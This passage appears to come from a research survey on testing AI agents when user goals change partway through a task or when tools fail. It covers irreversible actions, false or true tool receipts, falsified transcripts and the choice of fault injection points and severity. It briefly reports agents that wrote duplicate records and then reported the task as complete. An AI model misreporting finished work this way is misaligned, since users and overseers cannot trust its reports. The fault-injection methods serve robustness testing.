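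The dialogues also grew from 13.2 to 37.1 turns, which might have explained the decline. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of 125 tasks with Qwen3.5-122B:

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Final task in a single turn | 0.778 |
| Final task in the first turn, then turns that change nothing | 0.734 |
| Changing requirements, with the same number of turns | 0.469 |

Extra turns alone therefore lower the score only slightly. But the remaining gap of 0.265 cannot all be attributed to changed instructions, because the changing dialogue also reveals the task in pieces. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, spreading out the task lowered the score by 36 points, and an accepted change lowered it by only about 6 more. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the IntentFlux paper reports two different mean scores for the same model on the medium version of these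 125 tasks, 0.367 in one place and 0.240 in another.

Each of the eight models completely solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when it received the final version in one turn, but only 18% to 26% in the hardest dialogues.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested gradual disclosure and revision separately. On school mathematics problems, revising a value alone lowered GPT 5.5's score only slightly, from 99% with a single message to 97% after two revisions. The model scored 96% when the user revealed details gradually and 87.5% after two switches to a different task.

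In their coding test, the agent also had to reconcile finished work with new instructions, because the next message arrived only when it submitted its code. GPT 5.5 solved 86% of the tasks from a single message and 90% after two revisions. The difference is only two of the 50 tasks, and each message gave the agent a new allowance of tool calls. The result still suggests that a strong model can adapt its own finished code, which is easy to edit.

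In IntentFlux's main test, by contrast, the instructions change before the agent has acted, so the losses come only from replacing the goal. Telling the model the final goal only partly solves that problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the exact final requirements before it answered, its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. The old dialogue remained in the transcript and apparently continued to interfere.

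Removing old text may help more. Chowdhury ran GPT-5 on tasks with real tool calls and goals that changed partway through. It passed 11% of them whether it restarted or continued with its full history. It passed 52% when it kept the environment but had its history replaced with a summary of completed and remaining work. The shorter transcript does not explain the whole gain, because the summary also did some of the reconciling for the agent.

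### Changes after an irreversible action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that an agent's ability to adapt depends on whether it can undo what it has already done. They divide actions into four classes:

| Class | In the reservation run | Cost if it conflicts with the new request |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent: changes nothing outside the transcript | Searching for flights | None |
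| Reversible: has an exact inverse | Saving a draft itinerary | Usually small |
| Compensable: a further action can make the result acceptable | Sending a confirmation, then a correction | Some cost is unavoidable |
| Irreversible: has no affordable remedy | A settled payment | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

(In the ordinary sense, "idempotent" also covers changes that are safe to repeat.)

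The argument is sound because the costs follow directly from the definitions, but it doesn't establish which actions conflict with a given request. Suppose the agent has paid a non-refundable 40-dollar fee to move the flight to 14 May, and the customer then asks for 16 May. The first fee is wasted, but it doesn't conflict with the new request, because the agent can still meet that request in full if the customer is willing to pay again.

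If the customer adds that the fees must not exceed 40 dollars in total, the same payment makes success impossible. As with a permanently broken tool, the grader should then give the agent credit for explaining the problem. The experimenter has to check each new request against the actions already taken, because the class of an action does not determine whether the agent can still succeed. An action's class can also change over time, for example when the old flight sells out.

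Zhai and colleagues changed the user's instructions while DeepSeek-V3 agents worked on simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks. The new instruction arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that knew the final request from the start averaged 3.79. Agents whose instructions changed averaged 3.17 when they restarted, 3.07 when they undid work back to the first conflict, and 2.78 when they continued without undoing anything. Restarting discarded an average of 11.4 finished steps, compared with 0.8 for the partial undo.

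When every tool was idempotent or reversible, runs that used the partial undo scored within 0.19 points of runs that had the request from the start. With harder-to-undo tools, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points, but it did not grow steadily as the share of such tools rose. The results are better evidence that these tools make a changed request harder to handle than that their share predicts the difficulty.

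Retractions caused the largest drop in score, from 4.94 when agents knew the final request from the start to 2.94 with the partial undo, although the paper calls them the easiest type. In the website study, retractions looked easy because the agent could often succeed without hearing about them, but here the agent had just acted on the requirement that the user withdrew.

The agents in IntentFlux had nothing to undo, so reversibility does not explain the losses there. Zhai and colleagues assume that the harness can always cut outdated material from the agent's context, but an ordinary harness leaves it there. Their argument is about reconciling finished work and does not cover replacing the goal.

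The harness itself can also cause a failure if the message arrives while a call is still running. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents output from the old run from taking effect while keeping any work that remains valid. Without such protection, the old call could move the booking to 14 May after the agent has correctly switched to 16 May, an error that should not be attributed to the model.

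### Scripted and simulated users

A scripted user sends fixed messages, as in the main tests by Tack and colleagues. Every agent receives the same changes in the same order, but the script has no reply to an unexpected question. A user simulated by another language model can answer such questions, but its wording and timing vary with the conversation and between runs.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated user a fixed list of goals. The user moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else, so quick and slow agents face the change at different points in their work. The benchmark counts a change as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a person. On airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from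 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task score, 69.9% against 59.5%.

A simulated user can inadvertently help the agent by repeating the task's requirements. In a second IntentFlux test, with 100 tasks that required live tool use, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 without instruction changes and 0.594 with them. When the simulated user restated the full request at the end, the changes no longer lowered the score, which was 0.720. Zhang and colleagues also checked 100 of the simulated user's messages and found that 96 faithfully expressed the planned change. Most of the others repeated requirements unnecessarily, which could also help an agent.

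## When the transcript and the environment disagree

When a customer changes the requested date from 14 May to 16 May, the agent's transcript is still accurate, because it shows the 14 May booking that is in the database. Many other injections make the transcript wrong. This suggests comparing the techniques by whether the transcript still matches the environment after the injection. If it does, the agent can find the error by comparing the transcript with the request; otherwise, it has to inspect the environment again.

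| Injection | Transcript shows | Database holds | Is the transcript true? | What happens if the agent trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action really executed | Booking moved to 15 May | 15 May | Yes | It can find the mistake and repair it |
| Fabricated action | Booking moved to 15 May | 12 May | No | It repairs an error that never happened |
| False success | Booking moved to 14 May | 12 May | No | It stops too early |
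| False failure | Change failed, booking still on 12 May | 14 May | No | It repeats the change |
| Unseen state change | Booking moved to 14 May | Back on 12 May | Only until the change | It stops too early |

Trusting a false transcript can be harmless. After the fabricated change to 15 May, an agent that believes the transcript will move the booking to 14 May, which is what the customer wanted. If the experimenter instead fabricates a second 40-dollar charge, an agent that believes the transcript will refund money the customer never paid. A fabricated action is therefore a useful test only if an agent that believes it and an agent that checks it would produce different results.

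Agents often fail to recover from their mistakes even when the transcript is accurate. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored 129 states in which an agent had just made a mistake, keeping its real history and the damage it had caused. Such mistakes can look like successes. For example, a tool that enables roaming on the wrong phone line still correctly reports that it worked. Twelve models continued from these states, and the best completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with guidance on how to repair the error. These rates include states that no agent could have repaired. *SecondChance* demonstrated a repair in 57 of the 129 states, proved it impossible in 15 and left the rest open.

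On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the error in place. In some of these, a duplicate payment remained.

Unlike a false failure, an unclear one such as a timeout leaves the transcript incomplete rather than false. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, created the same uncertainty by returning a server error whether or not the agent's write had taken effect. They counted it as a mistake to repeat a write that had succeeded or not to repeat one that hadn't, so an agent could not pass by always retrying or never retrying. With this fault alone, the weaker models failed an average of 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

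An agent can still guess from the type of error whether a write succeeded. In Li's tests, agents duplicated writes more often when a server error hid a successful write than when a timeout did. After a server error, the duplication rate was 8% for the six strongest models and 47% for two weaker ones. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

An unseen state change involves no false message at all. Liu and colleagues call an observation oᵢ stale at step j if it is still in the transcript but no longer matches its source R:

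oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

An outdated observation was true when the agent made it, so rereading the old message cannot reveal that the environment has since changed. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), where a coding agent's workspace changes during the task, all 17 systems scored zero on tasks with outdated evidence, so the result doesn't show which ones cope better.

### True and false receipts

A false success fault, such as the one He and colleagues used, keeps the tool's message and changes what the database holds. Pakhomov and colleagues varied the message and the database independently, which shows how the effect of one depends on the other. They used AppWorld, where the agent writes Python code to carry out a request, and built each comparison as follows:

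1. GPT-5.5 worked on a task until it first succeeded in changing an app's data, with part of the task still to do. The researchers froze the run there.
2. They either kept the app's confirmation, such as "Draft created", or replaced it with an error message ending "no application data was changed."
3. They set the database to its state either before or after the write.
4. A model took over and tried to finish the task.

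The main test used 65 tasks and two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ran every combination twice, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

| | Write absent | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28.5% (false receipt) | 48.9% (true receipt) |
| Failure receipt | 45.4% (true receipt) | 38.5% (false receipt) |

The effect of a success receipt, compared with a failure receipt, depends on the database:

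- With the write absent, it is 28.5 − 45.4 = −16.9 points.
- With the write present, it is 48.9 − 38.5 = +10.4 points.
- The difference between these effects, called the interaction, is 10.4 − (−16.9) = 27.3 points.

The same receipt helped agents when it was true and hurt them when it was false. The interaction would be zero if the receipt had the same effect in both databases, but its 97.5% interval runs from 14.2 to 41.5 points, so the direction is clear although the size is uncertain. Agents that received a true failure message did almost as well as those whose write had succeeded.

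False failure receipts often led Claude Sonnet 5 to write the same data twice. In 40 of the tasks, the original write had added a row to the database. When that row was present, Claude added an exact copy in 51.25% of runs after the false failure receipt, compared with 3.75% after the true success receipt. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 18.8% and 11.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 apparently relied more on the database when deciding whether to repeat the request. It repeated the request in about half of its runs when the write was absent and in 16% when it was present, with no clear difference between the receipts. The false failure receipt still lowered its success rate by 13 points, so duplicate writes probably don't explain the whole loss.

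The two receipts differ in content as well as in whether they are true. Only the failure receipt states that no data changed, which encourages the agent to repeat the write. The success receipt sometimes contains an identifier, such as the number of a sent email, that the agent may need later. These differences may explain part of the interaction. The study didn't include receipts with matching content, which would have separated the effect of content from the effect of truth.

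The false receipts were also artificial. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 writes that reported success had taken effect. The experiment shows what happens when a receipt is false, but not how often false receipts occur.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. Among these, the interaction reached 61.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o. It was clearly positive at the 95% level in all eight models except GPT-4o mini, where it was 2.4 points. GPT-4o mini repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the receipt or database, so it may have largely ignored the receipt.

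The size of the interaction is harder to compare across models than its direction. Only GPT-5.5 continued its own run, while the other models inherited its history. Claude Sonnet 5 had a smaller interaction than GPT-5.5 (15.4 points against 39.2), but it completed only 16% to 28% of tasks across conditions, so its success rate could not fall as far.

### The correct value as a note and as a completed action

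The AppWorld experiment varied the environment as well as the transcript. In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues kept the environment fixed and changed only how the transcript presented the correct answer. They used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in the empty slots of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, after using tools to work out what belongs in each one.

The experiment started from 319 frozen states, each taken two thirds of the way through a task. In every state, the agent had entered a wrong value and the tool had confirmed the entry. Each state had four versions, all with the wrong value in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued once from every version for up to 24 steps, for a total of 2,552 runs.

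The recovery score is the share of the next three unfinished slots (or two, if only two remained) that held the correct value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished.

| Version | What the transcript contains | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | The agent's wrong entry and its confirmation | 50.1% |
| Falsified (F) | The same call and confirmation, rewritten to show the correct value | 43.7% |
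| Truthful note (T) | The original, plus a message that identifies the wrong entry and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Neutral note (N) | The original, plus a message of the same length with no useful information | 50.6% |

The neutral note controls for the effect of adding a message. The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points compared with it, and the falsified call lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the original. The study's main measure is the gap between these effects:

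D = (T − N) − (F − O) = 15.2 − (−6.4) = 21.6 points.

The correct value appears in both the truthful note and the falsified call. If agents just copied correct values from the transcript, they should have done better with the falsified version than with the original, which shows only the wrong value. They did worse, so how the value was presented in the transcript must have mattered.

A likely explanation is that agents use the transcript to work out what remains to be done. The truthful note and the falsified call both give the correct value, but only the note shows that the grid still holds the wrong one. The falsified call makes the slot look finished, so the agent has no reason to return to it. Software that shortens or tidies long transcripts could cause the same problem if it replaces a failed step with the correct result but leaves the step's effects in the environment.

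This explains only part of the 6.4 points lost to the falsified call. The slot the call concerned accounted for 2.3 points. Other slots accounted for the remaining 4.1, and the researchers have not established why.

The gain from the truthful note was more local, with 11.6 of its 15.2 points coming from the slot it named. Much of the benefit came from supplying the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note with only that value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original transcript, and the full note raised it by 16.5. A note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Similarly, in one of the three task sets used by Dokme and colleagues, telling agents that they had made an error, or where it was, changed almost nothing. Repair guidance raised corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs.

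To test whether agents use the transcript as a guide to remaining work, Pakhomov and colleagues falsely marked one or neither of two slots as successfully filled, and separately repaired one or neither of them in the grid. They scored only slots they had neither marked nor repaired. A repair improved scores on these slots by 4.6 points more when the false claim was about the repaired slot than when it was about the other one. No version revealed the answers to the scored slots, so agents could not have gained by copying them. The evidence is limited because only one of the two slots produced the effect and the researchers collected 4,068 of the 4,320 planned runs.

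The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness either. The note comes from the user and leaves the wrong value visible, while the falsified call appears to be the agent's own and hides that value. Some models question an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else, which could favour the note. The experiment didn't include a false note or a truthful change to the original call, which would help separate these effects.

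The step limit is another weakness. Overall, 71.4% of runs used all 24 steps, ranging from 60.3% with the truthful note to 80.1% with the falsified call, so some agents might have recovered with more steps. The limit probably didn't create the gap, which was already 26.2 points after six steps, when over 92% of runs in every version were still running. On AppWorld, the limit stopped only 4 of 1,040 runs.

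The study tested only two models, and both continued runs by other models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna). The tested models might respond differently to a falsified version of their own work.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose the reservation agent has really moved the booking to 15 May, and the experimenter wants to know how much this mistake lowers its chance of success. A control that only rewrites the transcript to show 14 May would contain a false success message, because the booking would still be on 15 May, and the comparison would no longer measure the mistake's effect.

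Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore distinguish two effects. The direct effect is what changes when the agent sees a different history while the environment stays the same. The total effect also includes what the error did to the environment. If Y(h, e) is the success rate with history h and environment e, and the subscripts mark the correct and wrong versions, then

direct effect = Y(h_wrong, e_wrong) − Y(h_correct, e_wrong)

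total effect = Y(h_wrong, e_wrong) − Y(h_correct, e_correct).

The direct effect can also be measured with e_correct in both terms, and the answer may be different. The AppWorld results show how much this matters. Take a write that fails and honestly reports its failure as the fault, and a successful write with a true receipt as the control:

| What differs from the successful write | Success | Change |
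|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.9% | |
| Receipt only | 38.5% | −10.4 points |
| Database only | 28.5% | −20.4 points |
| Receipt and database | 45.4% | −3.5 points |

The total effect of the failed write is a loss of only 3.5 points. Changing just the receipt or just the database does more harm than changing both, because either change alone makes the transcript false. The two separate losses add up to 30.8 points, and the interaction is the 27.3-point difference between that sum and the total effect. The direct effect of a failure receipt depends on the database. It lowers success by 10.4 points when the write is present and raises it by 16.9 points when the write is absent.

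Pakhomov and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they varied both the transcript and the grid on AgentCE-Bench. Correcting the transcript alone lowered the average score of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 5.5 points. Correcting the grid alone raised it by 3.1 points, and correcting both raised it by 1.4 points, as calculated from the published differences. An experimenter who corrected only the transcript might conclude that the original error had helped the agent. But the interaction was just 3.9 points and was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

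One way to measure the total effect is to start both branches before the error, with one agent booking 15 May and the other 14 May. Each branch then has a true transcript, and any later steps follow from its own booking. Another way is to start from a later frozen state and change the history and the environment together, which requires correcting the original call and every later message that mentions 15 May.

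Correcting only the environment leaves the opposite mismatch, because the agent's history still contains the old error. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested this in 24 groups of runs by biomedical research agents. Each group had a healthy version and an altered one, which differed in the visible history and in scores stored by a tool. The agent's citations differed from those in the healthy version in 6 groups when it continued from the altered version, in 7 when only the tool's scores were restored, and in 2 when the history was restored as well. Repeating the healthy version also changed the citations in 2 groups. The agents' final verdicts were the same in every condition.

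## Choosing the injection point and the severity

After choosing a technique, an experimenter has to decide when in the run to inject the fault and how severe to make it. If the reservation agent's first lookup returns a server error, the agent can try again because nothing has changed yet. If the same error occurs after the agent has asked to move the booking, the agent has to find out whether the change went through. If a search returns the error after the customer has received a correct confirmation, the error probably has no effect.

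### Four rules for choosing the point

| Rule | In the reservation run | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chance per call | Each tool call has a 10% chance of failing | Reaches points that nobody thought to test | Runs get different numbers of faults in different places |
| Numbered call | The third tool call fails | Every run that reaches the call gets one fault | The third call may be a search in one run and the change in another |
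| Fraction of the task | The fault comes 60% of the way through | Treats short and long runs alike | Needs a finished run to measure the length |
| Event | The first call that changes the booking fails | The fault has a similar meaning in every run | Some runs never reach the event |

Injecting a fault at a fixed call number works best near the start of a task, before the agents' paths diverge. Injecting it at a fixed fraction of each agent's usual run length corrects for differences in speed but not in the order of work. At 60% of the usual length, one agent may still be comparing flights while another has already changed the booking. Using a fraction of the step limit is worse, because an agent that finishes in 12 of 100 permitted steps never reaches a fault set for step 60.

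Event rules need a precise trigger. In Kaynar and colleagues' testbed, each task names a tool and text that must appear in the call's arguments, so the fault starts at a known point for every model. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool for teams of agents. It can select a fault by the phase of the work, the acting agent or the message channel. For example, an experimenter could delay only the planner's handoff to the programmer.

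When an event changes data, a small shift in the fault's timing can matter a lot. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, injects faults into the underlying network so that agents with different interfaces can face the same physical fault. If the fault strikes partway through a change, a basic interface may leave the change half made, while a more protective one undoes it or retries it safely. An experimenter who chooses "the first database write" as the injection point therefore also has to specify whether the fault comes before, during or after the write.

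### How many faults does a run meet?

If each call fails independently with probability p, a run of n calls meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 10% per call, the results depend heavily on the length of the run:

| | 10 calls | 30 calls |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 35% | 4% |
| Exactly one fault | 39% | 14% |
| Two or more faults | 26% | 82% |
| At least one fault | 65% | 96% |
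| Average number of faults | 1 | 3 |

With a fixed fault rate per call, the number of faults an agent meets depends partly on its own behaviour. An agent that checks each change makes more calls than one that never checks, so it meets more faults. A fixed rate can therefore penalise the checking that recovery requires.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, three agent frameworks worked on the same 25 tasks with the same fault settings, but received an average of 8.6, 2.3 and 1.8 faults per run. Some of this gap reflects how the frameworks respond to failure, because a lasting fault recurs each time the agent calls the broken tool.

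In the same study, 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition (12.2%) received no fault, and in at least 17 of these the agent made no tool call at all. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding the unexposed runs increased the measured loss in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. However, it also selects runs by what the agent did, since an agent that avoids tools drops out of the comparison. Reporting both figures is therefore safer.

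Some designs guarantee a fault. *MA-Mesh* (2026), a study of agent teams, requires the disturbance to affect at least one agent in every run. The AnTrap benchmark restarts a run if no fault has occurred, which tends to discard short runs. AnTrap also allows only one fault per run, which shifts the injection point towards the start. With a 16% chance at each step, half of the faults in long runs occur within the first four steps and about 83% within the first ten.

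Drawing the call number before the run begins avoids this. If every clean run of a task has at least six calls, the experimenter can pick a number from one to six with equal probability and inject a single fault at that call. An agent that makes extra calls then encounters no extra faults. A run may still end before its fault occurs, but only if the agent makes fewer calls than in any of the clean runs.

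### The point of commitment

A call number says little about how much the call matters. Shah's rule for finding the step at which a run becomes committed measures this directly. Let qₖ be the share of continuations that succeed when the agent repeatedly chooses again from step k of a finished run, and let y be the original outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The point of commitment is

k* = the largest k at which qₖ clearly differs from y.

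Suppose the reservation agent misreads the request and ends with the customer on 15 May. Choosing again might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Step at which the agent chooses again | Original action | Continuations that end on 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the booking | 92% |
| 2 | Search for flights on 15 May | 90% |
| 3 | Move the booking to 15 May | 30% |
| 4 | Send a confirmation | 2% |
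| 5 | Tell the customer that the work is finished | 0% |

The mistake begins at step 2, but the run isn't committed to it until step 3, because the agent still sometimes rereads the request at step 3 and picks the right date. Step 1 looks important only because choosing again at that step also replaces steps 2 and 3.

For a successful run, the rule finds the last step at which the agent could still have gone wrong on its own. A wrong action inserted at or before this step may change the result, but one inserted much later may have no effect. The rule is less useful for changes to the environment. If the experimenter reverses the booking in the database after the confirmation, the outcome changes even though none of the agent's remaining choices would have changed it.

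The point of commitment also depends on the model. An agent that usually notices the wrong date at step 4 and repairs it is not yet committed at step 3. If each model receives the fault at its own point of commitment, the better model receives it later, after more wrong steps. A comparison between models should inject the fault at one shared point, perhaps the first write, and treat each model's point of commitment as a finding. The root cause that Hu and colleagues looked for in failed runs depends less on the model, because it requires only that the task could still be completed, not that the agent was likely to complete it.

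The method requires many continuations per step. If the true success rate after a step is 10%, 30 continuations will include at least one success 96% of the time, but 10 will include one only 65% of the time. Testing five steps with 30 continuations each takes 150 partial runs for a single original run, and the environment must be restored exactly for each one.

### Early or late?

An error injected early can affect more of the run, but the agent also has more steps in which to find and repair it. If the error is injected late, the agent may run out of steps or finish before it sees any evidence of the error. Whether an early error does more damage than a late one probably depends on whether later steps check earlier ones.

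The available comparisons suggest that early faults do more harm than later ones when the work runs in one direction. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, changes near the start of a model's reasoning lowered its accuracy more than later changes did. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a tool that alters the language model's replies before they reach the agent's software. According to its documentation, position mattered most in pipelines, where each agent passes its work to the next, and a single early fault lowered the success rate by up to 84 percentage points. This maximum is weak evidence about agents that can return to their earlier work.

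Some experiments test the effect of how long an error has gone uncorrected, rather than where it occurs. Bu and colleagues kept the mistake in the same place and changed only whether agents took over one or five steps later.

A fair comparison of early and late faults also has to control the number of steps left. Kraishan found that 23.2% of runs reached the step limit without a fault, and between 24.8% and 31.7% reached it with one, depending on the type of fault. Under such a limit, a late fault may look harder to recover from only because fewer steps remain. The experimenter can avoid this by giving every run the same number of steps after the injection. The fault should also stay the same, because a failed lookup at the start and a failed payment at the end differ in much more than position.

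### What makes a fault severe?

Severity has at least six dimensions:

| Dimension | Milder version | Harsher version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | The fare is wrong by 2 dollars | The fare is wrong by 200 dollars |
| Visibility | The tool returns an error message | The tool returns a believable wrong date |
| Persistence | One call fails | The tool stays broken for the rest of the run |
| Number of faults | Only the search fails | The search, the change and the confirmation all fail |
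| Cost of repair | The agent repeats a search | The agent has to rebook, pay a fee and write to the customer again |
| Reversibility | The agent has saved the wrong draft | The agent has bought a non-refundable ticket |

These dimensions can work against each other. A fare that's wrong by 200 dollars would cost the customer more than one that's wrong by 2 dollars, but the agent is also more likely to notice it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, models repeated absurd answers from search tools far less often than plausible ones. Persistence can change which response is right instead of only making the same response harder, since retrying solves a brief outage but doesn't help when a tool has permanently failed.

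The order of severity also depends on what the experimenter measures. In Kraishan's tests, permanently losing a tool was the fault that clearly changed the final database, unlike the corrupted values described earlier, which agents often missed. The lost tool is therefore more severe if the experimenter checks only the database, but checking what the agent tells the customer might change that ranking.

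Combining fault types can hide a relationship between noticing a fault and recovering from it. When Kraishan pooled them, the two seemed unrelated. Within a given fault type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. When Kraishan also held the model fixed, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer clearly different from no effect.

The ranking of faults by damage also differs between benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found that changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while changes to the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. Redundant information was the most damaging kind of change on APEX-Agents, and missing information was the most damaging on Toolathlon.

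In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), raising the fault level from low to high lowered an unprotected agent's success rate from 92% to 64% at activating a customer's account, but only from 100% to 96% at handling an invoice. The paper suggests that the level mattered more where repeating an action could do harm. A label such as "high severity" therefore describes the injector's settings, not how hard the agent's problem is.

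### When a truncated reply does more harm than a crash

AgentChaos directly compares fault types. Its results page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, covers 65 fault configurations. Of these, 48 are every combination of six faults, two targets (the text of the model's reply or its tool call) and four schedules: a single failure, failure on every call, a 30% chance of failure per call, and failure on the first three calls. The other 17 test combinations of faults or particular positions.

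The six faults fall into three classes:

- **Crash:** a server error or a timeout.
- **Omission:** an empty reply, or a reply cut to 30% of its length.
- **Wrong form:** garbled characters, or data in an unexpected format.

In the experiments, truncated replies lowered success the most, even more than crashes, which lose the whole reply. According to the page, this is because agent software recognises crashes and tries again, but passes empty and truncated replies to the next stage as valid output. Methods for diagnosing faults from the logs identified truncation with only 4.3% accuracy.

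A fault can be hard to detect without doing much harm, though. The AgentChaos documentation ranks wrong-form faults as the hardest to detect and the most dangerous, but garbled text was the only fault whose average loss stayed below 7 points. A model can often understand text despite a few damaged characters, but it cannot recover a plan when 70% of it is missing.

The comparison between crashes and omissions also depends on how the injector delivers the crash. In an example record in the documentation, the "HTTP 500" message appears as the text of the model's reply. If server errors are always delivered this way, ordinary retry software treats the request as successful, and the agent system has to recognise the error in the text. A real HTTP 500 could trigger an automatic retry and do even less harm.

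The same set of faults affected some agent systems much more than others. The table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The tests used four language models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
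| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

According to the results page, the systems rank identically with all four models, and design, not the model, determines robustness. The table supports only part of this. MapCoder is clearly the most fragile with every model, but the order of the other three systems changes. EvoMAC loses the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models.

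A fifth system, a single coding agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. This system may recover well, but task length also matters, because one or three failed replies are a small share of a long coding run but could be most of a short exchange about a programming problem.

### Fault levels in ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* combines fault severity with repeated attempts and reworded requests. Its reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), gives the average probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task when the experimenter rewords the request to degree ε and makes the tools fail at level λ. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time and four times in a row 66% of the time.

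At ε = 0.1, the software uses synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds distractions or corrections. The fault levels have these settings:

| Level | Calls with a fault | Mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 7.5% | 40% timeouts, 30% slow responses, 30% empty responses |
| λ = 0.2 | 17.5% | 25% timeouts, 25% temporary rate limits, 20% partial responses, 15% changed schemas, 15% stale data |
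| λ = 0.3 | 27.5% | 15% each of timeouts, dropped connections, lasting rate limits and partial responses; 20% each of changed schemas and cascading failures |

λ is a label for a package of settings, not the actual fault rate. Moving up a level makes faults more frequent and also replaces some of them with other kinds. If success falls between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the experimenter cannot tell whether the extra faults or the new kinds caused the fall. To measure the effect of frequency, the mix has to stay fixed.

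Gupta tested only part of the surface, with two attempts per task, three values of ε, and λ at 0 and 0.2. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, attempted 20 tasks with two agent designs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the published reliability falls from 96.88% with no disturbance to 84.0% with the strongest rewording and faults combined. Neither percentage gives a whole number of runs out of the 80 at a single point on the surface, so the exact drop is uncertain.

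A separate test compared single fault types with a mixture. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 93.75% with rate limits and 96.25% with the mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm. But each condition had 80 runs, so the difference between rate limits and the mixture is two runs, which could easily be chance.

Scheduling tasks averaged 2.1 tool calls and travel tasks averaged 5.4. With a 17.5% chance of a fault on each call, roughly a third of scheduling runs and two thirds of travel runs would have at least one fault. Scheduling could look more robust for that reason alone.

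### Failure rates on long tasks

In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the failure rate but kept the type of fault the same. They rejected each tool call at random with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while Qwen3.5-122B filled the empty slots in a course timetable. Performance fell at 0.1 and further at 0.3, and it fell most on tasks with more empty slots or more misleading options.

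Almost every run on these tasks contains many faults. Without injected failures, the model averaged 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark. If each step is one tool call, a run of that length would contain about 16 rejections at a rate of 0.1 and 47 at 0.3. Tasks with more empty slots take more steps and so receive more rejections. Their greater sensitivity may come from the number of rejections rather than greater difficulty in recovering from each one.

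An agent that repeated every rejected call would need 1/(1 − p) attempts per successful call on average, or 1.43 at the higher rate. This would lengthen a 156-step run to about 223 steps, well below the limit of 600. Most tasks should therefore have remained possible, and the loss suggests that the agent responded to rejections in less useful ways or that the error messages disrupted its work.

The evidence is limited to one model and one of the benchmark's six subjects. The timetable set has only one task for each combination of empty slots and misleading options, so the results for any one combination could be due to chance.

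### The dose set and the dose delivered

The fault rate in a configuration file may differ greatly from the rate at which errors reach the agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with faults in 20% of calls. They measured robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, and the paper concludes that models handle technical failures gracefully.

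Before the agent sees a fault, however, the injector gives the call up to three more chances, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that still fail is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or 2.1%.

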